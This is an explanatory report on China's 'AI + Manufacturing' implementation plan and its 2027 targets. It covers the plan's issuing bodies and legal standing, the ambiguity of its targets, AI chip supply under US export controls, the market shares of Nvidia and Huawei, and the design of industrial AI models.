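# China's "AI + Manufacturing" plan and its 2027 targets

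## What the plan says and where it came from

The "AI + Manufacturing" plan is a Chinese government policy for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the country's factories. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), China's industry regulator, drew it up with seven other central bodies. They finalised the text on 25 December 2025, and MIIT published it online on 7 January 2026 as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The document has a paragraph of 2027 targets, 21 tasks for reaching them, and two appendices, one with guidance for industrial sectors and the other for individual firms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced an English translation in March 2026. Its editors note that the appendices are unusually detailed for a national AI policy in China and that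 the plan emphasises AI agents.

### Basic terms

Most AI today consists of models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a body of data. It happens occasionally, usually in a data centre full of specialised chips. Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, and it goes on all day. On a production line, the model may have to run on a computer beside the machine and produce an answer within milliseconds.

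A large model is a general-purpose model trained on very large amounts of data, like the language models behind chatbots. An industry model is a large model trained or adapted for one sector, such as steel or chemicals. The plan also includes small models, which do one narrow job and run on modest hardware.

CCTV's *我国加速推进“人工智能+制造”专项行动* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, illustrates several of these terms with an example from a steelworks. The plant cuts steel into semi-finished pieces called billets, and a cut in the wrong place leaves a billet too heavy or too light. Experienced workers used to judge the cut by watching the flame and listening to the furnace. Engineers then trained an AI system by having it learn from five years of production records and 2,000 items of the workers' know-how. The system now cuts billets with an error of no more than 0.2%, and each decision it makes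 about a new billet is an example of inference. Chinese officials call a defined use of AI in a firm, such as billet cutting, an application scenario, and the plan counts uses of AI by application scenario.

CCTV calls the steelworks system an agent. The word usually means an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of a task, using software tools or machines. *工业智能创新发展报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, defines an agent more loosely as a combination of hardware and software that unites perception, decision and execution. A machine that weighs a billet, picks the cutting point and cuts fits that definition, though it may not do much planning. One of the plan's targets is a number of agents, but the plan doesn't define the term, so which systems count toward the target depends on the definition used.

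### The eight issuing bodies

MIIT supervises manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry, and runs many of the programmes that award official titles to Chinese factories. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and data, and requires developers to register generative AI services offered to the public. The National Development and Reform Commission drafts the country's five-year plans and approves large investment projects. The National Data Administration, which answers to that commission, makes policy on how firms and governments collect, share and trade data.

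The other four have narrower roles. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission acts as the state's shareholder in the large centrally owned companies, including steel, oil, power and aircraft groups, so it can push some of China's biggest factory owners to adopt AI without issuing a rule. The State Administration for Market Regulation regulates competition and product quality and includes the national standards body. The Ministry of Education oversees the universities that are to train engineers in both AI and manufacturing, and the Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade and investment.

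Neither the Ministry of Finance nor the Ministry of Science and Technology signed the plan. That fits its closing section on funding, where the eight bodies that signed propose coordinating "existing funding channels" and drawing on a national AI investment fund, but commit no new sum. Chinese plans often list the responsible departments after each task, but none of the 21 tasks here has a named lead among the eight.

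### Legal standing

"Opinions" (意见) are a standard type of Chinese official document in which an authority tells subordinates how to handle a problem. Implementation opinions do this for a policy that a higher authority has already adopted. They rank below the laws of the National People's Congress, the regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet) and the formal rules of ministries. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a document of this rank cannot create a fine or any other penalty. A private manufacturer therefore breaks no law by ignoring the plan.

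Most of the plan's orders use verbs such as "promote", "support", "encourage" and "explore", which fits the document's rank. Where the guide for firms touches on legal duties, it refers to existing statutes, including the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and a firm that mishandled its data would be liable under those laws.

SESEC's *MIIT Releases Implementation Opinion on “AI + Manufacturing”*, a notice for European companies from an EU-backed standards project, makes a stronger claim. According to the notice, the policy "demands deep structural localization" and makes alignment with Chinese data-governance standards mandatory. This overstates the legal requirement, since the plan only promotes a voluntary national standard on data management. The claim may prove more accurate in practice, because foreign suppliers will find the standard hard to avoid if large Chinese buyers and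 industry data platforms come to expect it.

The plan carries much more force for officials and state-owned firms, because they receive it as an instruction from above. Local governments respond to such instructions with their own plans and money. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), issued on 7 July expressly to carry out the national plan, offers up to 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) for work on core technologies such as industrial models and agents.

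### Earlier policies

The plan draws on Made in China 2025, the programme that the State Council adopted in 2015 to move Chinese industry from low-cost assembly towards advanced products in ten priority fields. CSET's translators point out that the sector guide opens with sentences lifted from the first line of that programme. The plan also draws on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in 2017 with stages leading to 2030, by which time China was to be a world centre of AI innovation. The 2017 plan predates large language models and aimed mainly to build up AI as a science and an industry.

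In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus Initiative on using AI across the economy, covering science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The "AI + Manufacturing" plan carries out the initiative for manufacturing, as its opening paragraph states.

MIIT had started more than a month before the AI Plus Initiative, though. Huanqiu's *工信部提出“人工智能+制造”行动,市场潜力预计逐步释放* (2025) describes the ministry's annual work programme on combining information technology with industry, which already included an "AI + manufacturing" action and a guide for firms. Gu's *从大模型到智能体集群，卡奥斯深耕AI+工业互联网场景* (2025) dates that programme to 11 July. So the State Council's document gave a higher-level mandate to work MIIT had already begun. In November the minister, Li Lecheng, wrote in a Party magazine that the ministry was drafting plans to take the initiative further, according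 to Ma's *China to unveil plans to integrate AI with manufacturing* (2025).

Some local governments issued their own plans first. The Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *重庆市促进实数融合推动“人工智能+制造”实施方案* (2025) is dated 30 December, eight days before MIIT published the national plan, and cites the AI Plus Initiative as its authority.

A second MIIT plan from the same weeks is easy to confuse with the "AI + Manufacturing" plan. China Electronics News's *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026) explains this second plan, which covers combining AI with the industrial internet, the networks and platforms that connect factory equipment. The second plan's targets run to 2028 and are separate from those of the "AI + Manufacturing" plan. They include network upgrades at at least 50,000 enterprises, according to a summary from China's State Council.

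### The 21 tasks and the two guides

The drafters divide the work into two parts. The first is the supply of AI, with chips, models and AI products as a business in their own right, which they call the "industrialization of intelligence". The second is the use of AI in the rest of manufacturing, which they call the "intelligentization of industries". The 21 tasks fall under seven headings, which mix the two.

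The first heading covers foundations: computing power (task 1), industry models (2), and "Model-Data Resonance" (3), a scheme in which firms collect and clean data according to what model builders need, and the data then improves the models. The second heading, the longest, covers where AI is to be used: priority sectors (4), every stage of production from design to after-sales service (5), leading and smaller firms (6), industrial regions (7), and a few fields that cut across sectors, such as energy saving and the industrial internet (8). The third covers products: machine tools, robots, aircraft and self-driving cars (9), consumer devices and humanoid robots (10), and agents (11).

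Tasks 12 to 14 cover AI companies of all sizes, laboratories and pilot bases (state-backed sites that test AI applications at close to production scale), and service providers that install AI for manufacturers. Tasks 15 to 17 cover standards, open source and talent. Task 18 deals with technical security measures and task 19 with government oversight of security. The last two tasks concern exports, foreign investment and international forums such as BRICS and the G20.

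The sector guide adds 24 points for raw materials, equipment, consumer goods, electronics and software. The guide for firms has 29 points, ranging from a first self-assessment to security once the system is in use.

### The 2027 targets

All the targets are in one paragraph near the start of the plan. The plan doesn't specify a month, but in Chinese planning documents "by 2027" normally means by the end of that year.

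| Target | Number | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and reliable supply of key core AI technologies | None | Which technologies, and how much foreign supply may remain |
| AI industry's scale and "enabling capabilities" among the world's highest | None | The measure of size and the rank that suffices |
| General-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 | What makes use "deep" |
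| Specialised industry models | Every sector | How finely to divide the sectors, and how good a model must be |
| High-level industrial agents | 1,000 | What an agent is, and what "high-level" means |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 | Size and quality |
| Typical application scenarios in wider use | 500 | How many firms must copy a scenario |
| Globally influential firms on whose technology many others build | 2 to 3 | What influence consists of |
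| Specialised small and medium-sized firms | "A group" | Nearly everything |
| Service providers that know both AI and industry | "A group" | Nearly everything |
| Benchmark enterprises, for others to copy | 1,000 | The criteria of selection |
| Globally leading open-source and open ecosystem | None | The basis of comparison |
| Stronger safety and security governance, and Chinese solutions for AI's development worldwide | None | Nearly everything |

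The target of 1,000 agents needs checking because not every version of the plan includes it. It is missing from *“人工智能+制造”专项行动实施意见*, a Chinese PDF of the plan that the financial news service Cailianshe posted on the day of release. The first news reports list the models, datasets and scenarios but don't mention agents either: Zhou (2026), *到2027年中国人工智能关键核心技术实现安全可靠供给*, for the state news agency Xinhua; Ma (2026), *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech*, for China Daily; and Xinhua's English report a day later, *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026).

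However, CSET's translation, made from MIIT's own web page, includes the figure. SESEC also worked from an MIIT page and lists it. The figure also appears in two later articles in the official press, Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026) and the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Steps up Efforts to Advance AI-assisted Manufacturing* (2026), a reprint from People's Daily Online.

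The Cailianshe PDF also differs from MIIT's version elsewhere. Its task 11 begins with conventional software, and it omits the app stores for agents. In task 6, it has leading firms explore new uses of AI in general, whereas MIIT's version has them develop and apply agents. It also omits the open-source licences designed for AI projects in task 16 and the clause in task 20 inviting foreign investment, which Science and Technology Daily reported on 17 January. The PDF is most likely an earlier draft that reached the press around the time of release, and the drafters probably strengthened the passages on agents before they finished. This explanation is a guess, but the 1,000 agents do appear in the official text.

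The press was less careful with the plan's wording than with its numbers. The Chinese phrase for the size of the AI industry is 稳居世界前列, which CSET translates as "firmly ranking among the highest in the world". 前列 means the front ranks, so second place behind the United States would satisfy it. 稳居 means to hold a position securely, which implies that China is already in them. Xinhua's English version, "remaining among the world's forefront", is close to the Chinese, but SESEC's "maintain global leadership" is not. SESEC also dates the release a year too early. The plan uses "globally leading" (全球领先) only for the open-source ecosystem.

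The headline of Ma's China Daily report is also inaccurate in referring to a "breakthrough in core AI tech". The plan lists breakthroughs as something to support under task 1, but its 2027 target is secure supply. A country could in principle reach that target by making enough chips of an older design at home, without any breakthrough.

Four of the targets are simple counts of agents, datasets, scenarios and benchmark enterprises. These are the easiest targets to check but perhaps the least informative, since officials largely decide what to count. This is most true of the benchmark enterprises, which the plan says to "select", so the government meets that target by publishing a list of 1,000 names.

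The target for scenarios is not much firmer. The plan calls for 500 to be popularised (推广), meaning that other firms take them up. In the People's Daily article, the chairman of Aluminum Corporation of China reports that his company alone developed more than 100 scenarios within a year, published 52, and built eight high-quality datasets. CCTV reported a national total of more than 1,000 for 2026 by late November, but it was counting scenarios that firms had built, so its figure can't be compared directly with the target. The difference between building scenarios and spreading them matters in China. *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'*, a briefing by the advisory firm China Policy, finds that the 151 typical cases and 40 core scenarios on the official list for 2025 cluster in sectors that were already highly automated, such as electronics, cars and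 steel.

The plan's dataset target is hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as a high-quality industrial dataset. The China Academy of Industrial Internet's *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025) says that the concept has no clear boundaries and that standards for grading such datasets are incomplete. The Jiangsu Provincial Government plans to build around 100 of them by 2027, as many as the national plan requires of the whole country, so either Jiangsu will meet the national target by itself or the two governments are counting different things.

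Two more targets include numbers, three models and two firms, but whether they are met depends mostly on judging if the models are in deep use and the firms have global influence. The remaining targets depend entirely on judgement, including the two that led the news reports, secure supply and world rank. Industry size could be measured, for instance by revenue in yuan, but the plan gives no figure.

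The targets do not include a share of factories using AI, a gain in productivity or a fall in defects. Other Chinese plans do set such figures. Chongqing's plan, for example, aims for 75% of key production processes at the city's larger industrial firms to be under numerical control by 2027. The eight bodies saw this gap. They published the targets before they had the tools to measure them, and in the closing section they order an estimate of the AI industry's size and a set of indicators for monitoring how far manufacturers apply AI.

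## Securing the supply of AI chips and computing power

The plan aims for a secure and reliable supply of core AI technologies by 2027. It has no explicit list of these technologies, but Task 1 comes closest, supporting breakthroughs in high-end training chips, inference chips for devices, AI servers, high-speed interconnects and operating systems for AI clouds. Foreign governments can cut off China's supply of some of these far more easily than others.

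### The five technologies

A training chip is an AI accelerator that does a very large number of multiplications at once, and these make up most of the work in training. Training a large language model takes thousands of these chips running for weeks. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. China is most vulnerable in this area because US rules restrict both the chips and the machines for making them.

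Inference chips for devices go into cameras, robots and controllers beside a production line. They do much less arithmetic than the chips used to train large models and run on a few watts, and Chinese factories can make many of them with older processes. Most fall well below the performance level at which US export controls apply. The controls are therefore less of a threat to a steelworks that wants a camera to spot scratches than to a company training a language model.

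An AI server is usually a cabinet-sized machine with eight accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and cooling. Chinese companies already assemble these servers in large numbers, but they depend on foreign parts.

Interconnects are the links between accelerators. During training, the chips exchange results after every step, and a slow link leaves them idle. Nvidia sells its own links with its chips, so a buyer who loses access to the chips also loses the links. Huawei developed a rival link called UnifiedBus, which it uses to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas SuperPoD clusters hold 8,192 Ascend 950 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei says the design can connect a million, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports. This approach uses more electricity because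 it takes more chips to do the same work.

A cloud operating system pools the chips in a data centre, divides jobs among them and restarts a job when a chip fails. Much of this software builds on open-source projects, so it is hard for anyone to withhold. Chinese developers' difficulty is that their data centres mix accelerators from many suppliers, each with its own programming tools.

### Fabrication, memory and software

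Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the older machines, so it can print much finer lines in one pass. China can buy neither EUV machines nor Nvidia's most powerful chips (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers, chiefly SMIC, instead use older machines to expose the same layer several times. The extra steps raise costs and cause more defects, so each silicon wafer gives fewer working chips. Many of the older machines are also foreign and need foreign parts and servicing.

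Memory is the other physical bottleneck. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and without enough HBM the processor sits idle waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's supply, and the US has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. Huawei's plans depend on China solving this supply problem. Its Ascend 970, due in 2028, is supposed to have 288 gigabytes of memory that moves 14.4 terabytes a second, three times the rate of Nvidia's H200. It is uncertain whether Chinese memory makers can produce comparable memory in volume.

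China also depends on foreign software for AI. For nearly two decades, programmers have written AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Washington can't recall software that is already in use, so a sudden cut-off is unlikely, but developers who change chips have to rewrite and retune code that already works. ServerNews reports that Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon, considers software to have been a bigger barrier than hardware, but says this barrier has shrunk over the past 18 months as leading labs came to rely less on CUDA's special features. HiSilicon has a commercial interest in making that claim. Better evidence of a change is that the AI company DeepSeek has just published tools to help other developers use Huawei's Ascend chips.

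### US export controls, Beijing's limits and the H200

As of early December 2026, Nvidia has stopped sending its licensed AI chips to China, Beijing is withholding approval for large imports, and Chinese companies risk losing the chips they rent abroad. A year earlier, the trade seemed about to reopen.

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. The newer Blackwell generation stayed banned. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 applications case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US collected a 25% tariff on them.

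Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

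Chinese officials caused most of the delay. They had started pushing companies towards domestic chips in 2025, after Washington banned even the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia had made to comply with earlier US rules. They let in the first H200s only in August 2026, for ByteDance and Tencent, and they decide on import licences one at a time. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that means Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware notes in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

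About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so running the whole stock would take up to about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

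On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Spread over that many chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each. A Chinese university's procurement notice in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) apiece, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stock as sales to China, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

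In the same week, the US government moved to restrict another route to banned chips, renting them in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

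Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the limit. Companies train leading models on clusters many times larger. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they could be diverted to China, but it exempts qualifying US-owned buyers. It leaves contract chipmakers fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

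### Who supplies China's accelerators

Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre accelerators in China from January to June 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

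Other estimates look very different.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Units, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% |
| Unit count printed by Tom's Hardware | Units, 2025 | Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20% |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | AI chips, 2025 | Nvidia about 40%, Huawei about the same |
| Bernstein | Forecast for 2026 | Nvidia 8%, Huawei about 50% |
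| TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, in June | AI server market, forecast for 2026 | All foreign suppliers 21% |
| TrendForce, as reported in August | Forecast for accelerators | All Chinese suppliers 90% |
| DIGITIMES, in July | AI chips | All Chinese suppliers above 50% |
| Huawei, in September | Sales in China | Huawei ahead of Nvidia |

Some of these figures disagree less than they seem to. The DIGITIMES article, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), counts all Chinese suppliers. The five Chinese companies IDC names have a combined 47% share, and IDC tracks six more, so its Chinese total is probably above half too.

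Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the company's claim but conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. He spoke three months after IDC's period ended, and "sales" could mean the number of chips sold or revenue. Huawei could have been behind in IDC's count for the first half and ahead by September.

By IDC's figures, the forecasts can't be right unless the market grows enormously in the second half of 2026. If Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips by June and none afterwards, they would make up 8% of the year's market only if China bought about 8.5 million accelerators, compared with about 4 million in 2025. Even a 10% foreign share would require a market of nearly 7 million.

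The estimates conflict even for 2025, which is already over. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers together 34% of that year's AI server market. The unit count gives Nvidia alone 55%. The two figures may measure different things.

Sources also disagree about whether Nvidia sold any chips to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the company officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese clients in the first half of 2026, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put its Chinese market share at zero in May. IDC's 678,000 chips must therefore include some that Nvidia doesn't count as sales to China, possibly old stock, weaker models or chips that arrived through other countries. So 34% is best treated as a rough estimate of what reached China.

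### From chips to computing power

Unit counts don't reflect differences in chip speed. Multiplying each company's unit count by the performance of its chips gives their total computing power. IDC's published figures don't break down shipments by model, so the example below assumes that each company shipped only one model.

If every Nvidia chip were an H20 and every Huawei chip an Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, Nvidia's 54% share of the two companies' chips would amount to only 19% of their computing power. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations a second, and Huawei's engineers have put the 910C at about 750 trillion. At those speeds, Nvidia's 678,000 chips would provide about 100 EFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) and Huawei's 572,000 about 429.

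| Measure and assumed chips | Nvidia's share of the two companies' total |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 54% |
| 16-bit arithmetic, H20 against 910C | 19% |
| 16-bit arithmetic, H200 against 910C | 61% |
| Memory speed, H20 against 910C | 60% |

If Nvidia's chips are counted as H200s, which perform 989 trillion operations a second, its share rises to 61%. Hardly any H200s had arrived in the first half of 2026, so this figure can't describe that period, but it shows how much large imports would change the market. The last row uses the rate at which chips read their memory, which is 4 terabytes a second for the H20 and 3.2 for the 910C. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. This makes the H20 reasonably good for inference, even though its arithmetic is slow.

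The 910C contains two processors in one package. If IDC counted them separately, the estimate of Huawei's computing power would halve and Nvidia's share in the second row would rise to 32%. All these ratings are peak figures, which no chip sustains in real work.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons of individual chips. Some analysts consider Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200, but Huawei rates it at 1,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about half the H200's speed. The Ascend 950 series reaches 2,000 trillion only in a coarser 4-bit format, which the H200 doesn't support.

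### Inference and frontier training

Domestic chips have made the most progress in inference, which is what factories mainly need. A trained model can often run on a few accelerators, so the links between them matter less than in training, and if one fails, another can repeat the request. Engineers have to adapt only the operations that the model uses. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend.

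Training is harder because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and a fault in one can stop them all. Researchers also keep changing the model's design, so they need software that can run operations nobody has optimized yet. Analysts quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* say training models like DeepSeek's still relies on Nvidia. One of them, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks DeepSeek and Huawei are probably putting significant effort into training future models on domestic hardware.

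Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted in the article, says this training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The article doesn't describe the signs, so its claim about every leading model calls for some caution. But the November rule on remote access makes sense only if US officials believe something like this has been happening.

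Some Chinese developers have trained large models in China on domestic chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. The speech-technology company iFlytek has trained its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and Zhipu used it to train GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026. But the models that made China's reputation in AI, such as DeepSeek's, still appear to have been trained on Nvidia chips. A model advertised as "adapted for Ascend" may have been trained on other hardware.

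### The national computing network

The rest of task 1 is about using the chips China already has. It requires one platform to connect computing centres and another to monitor and schedule capacity across the country. Electricity is cheap in the west of China, but most customers are in the east. Since 2022 a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" has encouraged companies to build data centres inland.

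A scheduling platform keeps a register of free chips, with their type and price, and sends each job to a suitable centre. This works for jobs that can wait, such as training an industry model or running a simulation overnight, but not for a machine on a production line that needs a response within milliseconds. For such uses, the plan promotes servers inside the factory, including some sold with a large model already installed. Choosing between on-site servers and the cloud is one of the first decisions a company introducing AI must make.

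The variety of chips limits the network more than distance does. A job written for Nvidia's CUDA platform won't run on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips until someone converts it. Until software hides these differences, the national pool will work like several smaller ones, and a company may wait for Nvidia chips while Huawei chips elsewhere sit idle.

According to CCTV, Yu Xiaohui, a vice-minister at MIIT, said in October 2026 that China's AI computing capacity was 2,592 EFLOPS and that officials should build interconnection nodes to use public computing power more efficiently. The numerical precision used for the figure was not given, which matters because many chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

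A rough check suggests the official figure of 2,592 EFLOPS refers to 16-bit operations. China added about 4 million accelerators in 2025 and 2 million in the first half of 2026. If those chips made up the whole total, they would average about 430 trillion operations a second, between the H20 and the 910C. Older chips must account for some of the total, which would lower the average, but the official figure is at least plausible.

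The figure includes foreign chips and does not distinguish idle accelerators from busy ones, so it is a poor measure of whether the supply is secure. China may make a more direct commitment. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, it has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national grid of AI data centres in which 80% of the chips would be domestic.

### Testing for "secure and reliable supply"

The Chinese government already uses the target's phrase, 安全可靠 ("secure and reliable"), for a technology procurement list. By August 2026 it had added domestic AI chips to that list for the first time, Tom's Hardware reports. Officials could cite the list in 2027 to declare the target met. Listed chips can win state orders more easily, but buyers may still be unable to get enough of them.

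Chinese suppliers could not yet meet domestic demand without foreign chips, though they may come closer if Huawei keeps growing at its recent rate. To replace Nvidia's units in IDC's count, Huawei would have had to ship 1.25 million accelerators in six months, more than twice what it did ship. Xu admits that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China. Prices also reflect the shortage. A quote in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year by late October, according to EconoTimes.

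China can't yet make a competitive accelerator without foreign machines or memory. SMIC's workaround avoids EUV but still uses imported equipment, and domestic HBM is unproven in volume production. This test result is the least likely to change by the end of 2027, since developing an EUV machine takes many years and building a memory industry takes almost as long.

Domestic chips would prove themselves for training if a Chinese developer used only them, from start to finish, to build a model that competes with the world's best. No leading model has been confirmed to meet that test. This could change quickly, because a single developer with a large enough Ascend cluster could do it, and the November rule gives Chinese labs a new reason to try.

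Manufacturers' ability to run their industrial models on domestic chips is the test closest to the plan's purpose, and the one China is nearest to passing. Small models for inspection and control need only modest chips, and developers are adapting larger models to Ascend chips. The plan could reach a reasonable version of its target for factories while China's leading AI labs remain short of chips.

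### Have the controls worked?

Huang argued for years that the controls mainly helped Nvidia's competitors. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the restrictions and that its Chinese rivals have since become "giants". The timing supports his argument, as Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year while Nvidia's fell by 44%, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased theirs. Xu says customers choose Chinese chips, although they are slower, because they can be sure of getting them.

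Lifting the controls would not necessarily bring the old market back. Beijing turned away most H200s when it had the chance to buy them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Brady Wang of the research firm Counterpoint expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there. If they are right, the controls sped up a policy that Beijing had already chosen, and Washington can't reverse it by allowing more chip sales.

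Supporters of the controls note that China's factories have no EUV machines, that demand for accelerators exceeds supply, and that people keep smuggling Nvidia chips into the country. Market figures also support their case. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 units while Huawei's rose by no more than 270,000, replacing at most about half of the loss. China's total for the first half of 2026, about 2 million accelerators, was no higher than its average half-year in 2025. The newer chips may well be faster, but a flat count is remarkable when AI companies elsewhere were buying all the chips they could get.

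Both sides have a good case, because the controls increased demand for Chinese chips but also limited their number and speed. The added demand probably matters more for inference by now, while the limits still matter more for frontier training. Beijing also contributed to the shortage by keeping out H200s that the US had licensed for sale. If the estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is correct, those chips could supply about 590 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, equal to nearly a quarter of China's official AI computing capacity.

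## Building industrial models and the data they need

Factories can run much of their AI on Chinese chips, but they also need models that suit their machines and materials. Tasks 2 and 3 of the plan cover these models and their training data. Developers can download a good general model for free, but production data is harder to get because thousands of companies hold it, often in a form that no model can use.

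### Cloud, plant and machine

In MIIT's plan, the models form a "cloud-edge-devices" system. The cloud is a distant data centre, the edge is a server inside the plant, and the devices are cameras, controllers and robots. General-purpose models, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, run in the cloud or on a large server. Developers often make industry models by training general ones further on a sector's manuals and production records, so industry models need similar hardware. Small models run close to the machine.

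Factories need small models partly for speed. Steel strip can leave a rolling mill at 20 metres a second. If sending a camera image to a data centre and getting a result back takes 100 milliseconds, two metres of strip go past. A small model on a computer beside the line that returns a result in 10 milliseconds cuts this to 20 centimetres, and it keeps working when the outside network fails.

The difference in cost is even larger. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes of memory, almost all that an Nvidia H200 has. A defect detector with 10 million parameters needs 20 megabytes and can run on a cheap chip inside the camera, so a plant with 200 cameras can afford a detector in each one. Engineers can also test a detector more thoroughly, because it receives one kind of image and produces one kind of output.

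Developers have several ways to shrink a model. *人工智能模数共振体系研究报告* (CAICT and the research arm of the train maker CRRC, 2026) lists distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and pruning, which removes connections that contribute little. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits per parameter instead of 16, the 70-billion-parameter model would fit in 35 gigabytes, though quantisation usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

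Large and small models can also divide the work. When a customer orders an unfamiliar grade of steel, a large model can read the order, look up similar past jobs and propose settings. Small models then predict temperature or spot defects while ordinary control software runs the machines. If a small model detects something odd, the large one can search maintenance records and suggest a cause to the operator. This keeps the large model out of decisions that must be made in milliseconds, where a slow or invented answer would do the most damage.

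### Adding physics

Engineers already have equations for much of what happens in a factory, and a model built without them has to learn the same relationships from data. The plan's sector guide therefore calls for models for metal producers that combine "physical mechanisms, process data, and environmental variables", and it makes a similar point about cement.

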